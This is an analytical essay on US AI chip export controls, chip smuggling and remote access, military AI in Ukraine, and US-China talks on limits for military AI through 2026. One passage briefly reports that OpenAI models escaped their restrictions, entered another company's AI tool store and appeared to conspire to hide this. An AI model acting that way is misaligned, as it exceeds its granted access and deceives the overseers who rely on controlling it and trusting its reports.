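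The rule gives each chip a score, now called total processing performance. To get it, an exporter takes the number of operations the chip can do in a second, in trillions, and multiplies that by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 does 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. On 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations, and the score comes out the same. The limit is 4,800. (Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds twice as high, on the assumption that the chip can skip half the work. The rule does not count that shortcut.)

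In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so officials thought slow links would be enough of a handicap. The links on Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600, so the company cut them to 400, left the computing power unchanged and sold the chip in China as the A800. It did the same to the faster H100, which became the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, the base for R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025.

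The Commerce Department dropped the link test in October 2023. It kept the limit of 4,800 and added lower limits that also depend on density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a designer could have avoided the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. A chip scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 now needed government clearance if its density was 1.6 or more, and one scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 needed it if its density was 3.2 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a score of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2.

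| Nvidia chip | Operations per second (trillions, 8-bit) | Score | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |

The score does not account for memory speed. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often slows it down more than the arithmetic does. The H20 reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, faster than the standard H100, so it was good for running models even though it was weak for training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, citing the speed of its memory and links.

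### From "as large of a lead as possible" to a 25 per cent payment

Biden's officials said they wanted to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as AI. In August 2024 Sanger asked how long the controls could delay China when smugglers were getting around them. The evidence of smuggling came largely from his Times colleagues Ana Swanson and Claire Fu, who reported that month on an open trade in banned Nvidia chips, including a $103 million shipment of servers containing more than 2,000 of them.

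Estimates of the total vary widely. Asia Times put the illegal trade at $1 billion or more, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024. Even the high figure is small beside what American companies were installing at home. The best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers despite the smuggling is that, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), they consistently named the shortage of chips as their main constraint.

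Trump reversed the H20 ban in July 2025, three months after imposing it. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the administration wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) reported. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China, and Trump said he had told the company he expected something in return for his permission. Liza Tobin, who was China director on the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the government was putting national security restrictions "up for sale". Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the H20.

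On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 per cent. Sanger analysed the decision for the Times. By the Commerce Department's measure, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 and more than three times over the limit. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration routed the chips from Taiwan through the United States on their way to China and charged a 25 per cent import tariff. Commerce also stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips that score under 21,000 and stay below a limit on memory speed, and began to review those applications case by case.

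Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites one unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who said administration officials had concluded that the sale carried little risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. According to Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025), Nvidia argued that keeping the company out of China only helped Chinese chipmakers catch up, which would also be a security risk. Nvidia had a commercial interest too, as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion that year.

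The decision drew opposition from both parties. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, attacked it in a Times opinion essay, *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy* (2025). Chris McGuire made the technical case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. He wrote that the H200 was better than anything Huawei planned to make for at least two years, and that Huawei's roadmap showed that its next chips would perform worse than its current best. If Nvidia shipped three million H200s in 2026, China could add at least three times as much computing power that year as it otherwise would.

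McGuire and the administration were measuring different things when they made seemingly contradictory claims about Huawei. Huawei's CloudMatrix system rivals Nvidia's best system of early 2025, but it uses 384 weaker chips to Nvidia's 72 and far more electricity. That approach works for a showpiece but is a poor way to equip a whole country when chips are scarce. The opponents had a much stronger case on quantity. The Carnegie Endowment cited estimates that, after adjusting for performance, American firms would outproduce Chinese ones at least twentyfold in 2025 and fiftyfold in 2026.

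The Wall Street Journal editorial *Trump Says Chips Ahoy to Xi Jinping* (2025) compared Trump to the post-Cold War "globalists" he denounces, who had trusted in the lure of commerce. The comparison fits Sanger's thesis but is a little unfair to Lutnick, whose aim was more modest. He hoped only to keep China buying, while the globalists hoped trade would change what China wanted.

### What happened when the chips went on sale

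In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The US had granted export licences, but Beijing was holding up the imports. The first substantial deliveries came in August. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, buyers had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

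Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, reported that several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia had probably not booked most of those 600,000 as sales, because $2.4 billion spread over that many chips comes to $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price.

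Lutnick's plan to keep China addicted therefore failed because Beijing declined the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Beijing had reason to be wary, since Washington had allowed the H20, banned it, allowed it again and then charged for it. Nvidia's argument is only slightly stronger. Chinese chipmakers did gain ground while Nvidia was shut out, but Beijing kept protecting them after Washington let Nvidia back in, so lifting the ban would not have been enough to stop them. This also supports Sanger's view over Kimmage's, because Beijing put self-reliance ahead of trade when it let 600,000 chips sit in a warehouse even though Chinese companies wanted them.

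The opponents' forecast did not come true either, but this was a poor test of their reasoning, because McGuire had described the effect of three million chips and far fewer arrived.

The evidence about Chinese models is more limited. Technopolis News states that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never cleared for China, but does not say what the signs are. If the claim is right, Huawei had not replaced Nvidia for the most demanding work, which weakens the administration's reason for selling the H200. It would also mean that the controls had failed to keep the best American chips from Chinese developers.

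They did not necessarily need smugglers for that, because export controls apply to chips that cross a border, and a Chinese company could rent time on chips in Malaysia without moving anything. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export controls lawyer, suggested to Technopolis News that the Blackwell training may have happened in data centres outside China. Smuggling and renting can also overlap. The United States is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

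On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China and whose chips have a combined score above 12 million. If the scores simply add up, about 760 H200s would reach that limit, so the rule covers sites that are quite small for the industry. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports.

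The rule is much stricter than anything Biden enforced, though the same administration had earlier allowed sales of the H200. Enforcement may depend on relations between Washington and Beijing. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and that Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left for Asia the day the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

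## Military AI and the case for agreed limits

Armies want advanced chips partly because their drones and satellites collect far more pictures than people can examine. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have AI go through drone footage. Google took a $9 million contract for part of the work, but its employees protested and in 2018 it declined to renew. Other companies continued the work. In an April 2024 article adapted from *New Cold Wars*, Sanger reported on the project's use in Ukraine and judged the results mixed. The Australian Financial Review reprinted the article as *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024).

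### Maven and drones in Ukraine

The earliest versions of Maven only picked out vehicles, people and buildings. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, nearly sixty companies had built parts of it, and the data company Palantir had brought those parts together on one screen. Image-recognition models mark likely tanks or rocket launchers and flag changes, such as a build-up at a base. The software combines these findings with intercepted communications and other data, and algorithms estimate where troops are heading. Operators see a map with possible targets in one colour and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in another, and a person then decides whether to act.

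Early in the war, an American officer showed the system to a Ukrainian general on a tablet at the Polish border. The general was certain his forces had retaken a city, but the data on the tablet indicated otherwise. He called a field commander and learned that the American was right. He was impressed, but also angry that the Americans would not fight beside him. Biden had forbidden that, so American staff at "the pit", an intelligence centre inside a US base in Europe, gave the Ukrainians general guidance but not precise targeting data. The Ukrainians built their own version from commercial satellite pictures, social media posts, drone video and the signals of Russian soldiers who had left their phones on.

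Field commanders told Sanger that the picture never reached soldiers in the trenches, though the Americans had hoped it would. Maven also made many mistakes. The Kyiv Independent cited Bloomberg figures from that period that put soldiers' accuracy in identifying a tank at 84 per cent and Maven's at about 60 per cent, or 30 per cent in snow. Image models have improved since, but at those rates human checks on Maven's suggestions were necessary.

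Ukraine used cheap drones to attack and to gather some of the precise targeting data that Washington withheld. In the summer of 2023, high school students near Kyiv were soldering Chinese parts into drones that cost about $350 each. Soldiers strapped on a one-kilogram charge and flew them into armoured vehicles or artillery crews. Russia had barely used electronic warfare in the first year of the war, but later learned to confuse the drones and sometimes to misdirect American HIMARS rockets. Ukraine still depended more on artillery shells than on software to survive.

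Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, responded by funding drones that would fly in swarms and keep working after losing contact with their operators. Jamming makes such drones attractive because they don't depend on a radio link. The Pentagon promises "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or ban weapons that choose their own targets. Both armies have since also avoided jamming by flying drones on long optical fibres, which keep a person at the controls but limit how far the drone can go.

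### What Biden's limits bound anyone to do

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, which Sanger covered with his Times colleague Cecilia Kang. The order used a Korean War-era law to make companies tell the government when they were training a very large model and share their safety test results. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used then. Companies did not need permission to train or release anything. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

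The order left most military and intelligence uses to a separate national security memorandum, which Biden issued in October 2024. The memorandum required agencies to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, and to protect the models' developers from foreign spies. A companion document listed forbidden uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to remove a person from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had stated the same rule in 2022, but any later president could drop it without asking Congress.

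The rule still allowed some AI in nuclear systems, such as software that sorts radar and satellite data for the people advising the president, and that may be sensible. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) argued again that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is at most a norm, a shared expectation about what states will not do. It is not a treaty, binds neither country, provides for no inspections and does not define control. Both leaders could accept it easily, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Still, it was the first time the two countries had agreed on a limit of this kind, and it gave other governments a stated position to hold them to.

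The statement also covers only the final decision, while much of what worries China comes earlier. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Times investigation by Chris Buckley, who reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese researchers fear that AI will help the United States find, track and strike their missiles before China can fire back. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could help Washington cut its nuclear decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is an estimate of what AI might do, not evidence that such a system exists. But a president with 90 seconds could do little except accept what the screen showed, so human control in the Lima sense would be only a formality.

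### The Pentagon, Anthropic and Mythos

American policy became much less orderly under Trump. Sanger and three Times colleagues, Dustin Volz, Ana Swanson and Julian Barnes, described the confusion in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove every product made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from the software they used for weapons and control systems. They had until 1 September, and any that missed the deadline risked losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the order for now.

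The order came out of a feud between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Congress had written no law specifically for these uses of AI, so a supplier's contract terms were serving in place of a public rule. Hegseth objected to a company setting such limits.

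The NSA wanted to keep Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. Senior NSA officials argued that without it, finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder. The NSA turned out to be exempt from the original ban. Current and former officials told Sanger and his colleagues that tests were under way to see whether Mythos could break into heavily protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

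These people had an interest in keeping a tool they liked, and most of them spoke anonymously. Other reporting supports the general picture but makes the NSA's position look less secure. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) found in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* that agencies were clamouring for the model while the White House stayed silent about whether they could use it. Two weeks later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the agency had been cut off. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September, despite the August reprieve for contractors, the Pentagon was still preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

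The administration also barred foreigners from using Mythos, including some who had helped invent it, but soon lifted the ban. In early August it told the leading developers that the government would review new models before release. Reviewers would check whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons.

The review exempts open models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and many of the best are Chinese. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy told Sanger and colleagues that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous. The objection is sound for American open models. But Washington has no obvious way to make a Chinese company submit to a review, and anyone could already have a copy of a published model by the time officials examined it. Pentagon officials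 rejected the charge that they were slow, and one said the department had put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release.

### Nuclear institutions and a voluntary review

A month later Sanger and Volz compared all this with how the United States had handled nuclear weapons, in an article that appeared in Italian as *Trump sottovaluta i rischi dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). They begin by contrasting warnings that AI might end civilisation, a risk some people put at 10 per cent, with the government's inability to agree on how serious the threat was.

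Several events that summer had made the warnings more urgent. OpenAI models escaped their restrictions, got into another company's store of AI tools and appeared to conspire to hide what they had done. More than 1,300 computer scientists then asked for AI development to slow down. Sanger and Volz compare their appeal to Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. On 9 September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build systems they said they feared. Three days later Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown, and his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman backed him.

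Sanger and Volz wrote that Washington gave no significant answer. It had created the Atomic Energy Commission and negotiated arms-control treaties from the 1940s to the 1980s, but its response to AI had been as light as possible. Trump told a reporter that he did not fear human extinction and was more concerned about losing the race to China. He then brought up Xi's coming visit, but talked about the state dinner rather than a possible agreement with Beijing. Sanger and Volz also found many holes in his executive order on AI, which set up a voluntary 30-day safety review that does not cover open models.

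They acknowledge that many computer scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. They also recall the "one per cent doctrine" that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, under which the White House was supposed to act on even a tiny chance that al-Qaeda would get a nuclear bomb. The precedent is awkward because the same thinking helped take the United States into Iraq to remove weapons that did not exist.

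"Light" describes the written rules better than the government's conduct. Officials had briefly cut foreigners off from Mythos and had told developers to expect a review of their new models, so they were willing to intervene. But they had changed course so often that neither companies nor China could tell what to expect next.

### Sanger's case for norms

Sanger makes his own argument for restraint most fully in *The Perfect Weapon*, where it concerns cyberweapons. The United States has the best offensive tools, but it also depends on computers more than almost any rival, so its ability to attack or retaliate doesn't protect it very well. A president who fears escalation may not retaliate at all. Sanger concludes that the country has an interest in persuading everyone to leave some targets alone.

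Sanger doesn't expect a traditional treaty to set these limits, because negotiators would need years and the technology would change before anyone ratified the text. He prefers norms that begin with protecting civilians, and he is sympathetic to the "digital Geneva Convention" that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed in 2017. Power grids, hospitals and election systems are the obvious candidates for protection.

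Washington can't ask for such rules while refusing to say what it does itself. Sanger thinks officials keep far too much about cyberweapons secret, and he contrasts this with the early Cold War. Nuclear weapon designs were secret then, but politicians and scholars argued in public about when a president should use the bomb, and the country gradually came to treat it as a last resort. Americans have had no similar debate about cyberweapons because for years their government would barely admit to having any.

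The last step is the hardest because it would also bind the United States. If power grids are off limits, the United States can't attack them either, and it had planned to black out Tehran and had put code in Russia's grid. Intelligence agencies dislike giving up options they may want later. The official who called the loss of Mythos "unilateral disarmament" made much the same objection about AI.

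Most of this argument is sound, but Sanger may expect too much of norms. In July 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Russia was already fighting there and might have rejected the word "peacetime", but China could not make that argument when the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon later broke into American utilities. Obama and Xi's 2015 deal on commercial hacking worked somewhat better for a while, probably because it was backed by indictments and the threat of sanctions. Openness about American tools would make Washington's position more consistent, but would not by itself give Moscow or Beijing a reason to comply.

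### How far the nuclear comparison goes

CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Sanger and colleagues quoted him but pointed out flaws in the comparison. Only governments held nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, and the basic technology has changed little in eighty years. Private companies, by contrast, build AI, sell it to the public and update many of their best models weekly. Gibbons (2026) goes further in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

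Verification is probably the most serious difference between nuclear arms control and limits on military AI. A satellite can count missile silos, and an inspector can measure enriched uranium. Nobody can tell from outside whether a drone waits for a person's approval before it fires, and an engineer could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspector had left. Training a frontier model is easier to detect, because it takes many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. So governments might be able to check a limit on the size of training runs, but could hardly check a limit on how armies use the finished models.

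Private ownership makes an AI treaty harder to keep. In 1946 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over the material for bombs, so an American president who signed a nuclear treaty controlled everything it covered. If Trump signed an AI treaty, he would still need new powers over several companies to carry it out. Open models are even harder to control, because no government can recall a file that people have copied all over the world.

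The fear of falling behind is familiar from the nuclear age. In 1946 the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international agency, but the Soviet Union, which was behind, refused to stop before it had a bomb. People who oppose a slowdown in AI answer every proposal by asking about China, which American experts told Sanger and colleagues was about six months behind or less in frontier models. China's position on AI is less rigid than the Soviet position was on the bomb, and some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of arms control. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who worked on the National Security Council, thinks they see a gap that may favour the United States. He said Beijing will not engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence but "they appear more interested in the case of AI".

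A sceptic could take that interest as a warning, because a slowdown helps whoever is behind. If nobody can check a limit, a country that keeps it also falls behind one that cheats. Cheating would be harder for the United States, where employees, courts and reporters like Sanger tend to expose secret programmes. One bad precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built an enormous secret germ-weapons programme.

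This argument is strong against capping what either side may build, but much weaker against narrow agreements that serve both sides even if neither trusts the other. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on how their warships should signal and keep their distance at sea. Neither deal needed inspectors, because each side could see whether the other was complying and neither side stood to gain much from an accidental war.

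Human control over nuclear launches is a slightly harder case for this kind of deal. A government that expects to lose its leaders and missiles in a first strike has a reason to automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union nearly did this with Perimeter, which could pass on the order to fire if commanders were dead, though a few officers in a bunker remained in the chain of command. Buckley found similar fears in Chinese military studies. A promise about launch decisions would therefore be more durable if both sides also discussed how they use AI to hunt for missiles, a much more sensitive subject.

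In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The Anthropic affair supports their argument, because a government that reverses its own orders within a month is in a poor position to propose rules to others. But hotlines and incident channels don't depend on domestic law, so the United States can set them up without waiting for Congress.

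### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi have mostly taken this narrow route. They discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and by July officials were planning the two governments' first talks on the subject since Trump's return, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their Washington summit in late September, they agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

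Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two leaders also launched a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. These agreements did not limit what either country could build or use.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its chip controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding on military AI. It goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent described its scope in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions"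 that AI makes, and later in the interview that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The second version would allow an autonomous drone to pick its own target as long as a general had ordered the offensive, which the first would rule out.

Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Biden and Xi's promise was also vague, but both governments included it in their official accounts of the meeting, whereas the detail of the Trump-Xi understanding comes from a television interview with a treasury secretary.

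Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the same day. The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but made no new arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). Three months earlier, Medeiros had said Washington couldn't get China to engage on the subject, but China had now agreed to discuss it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unfinished business.
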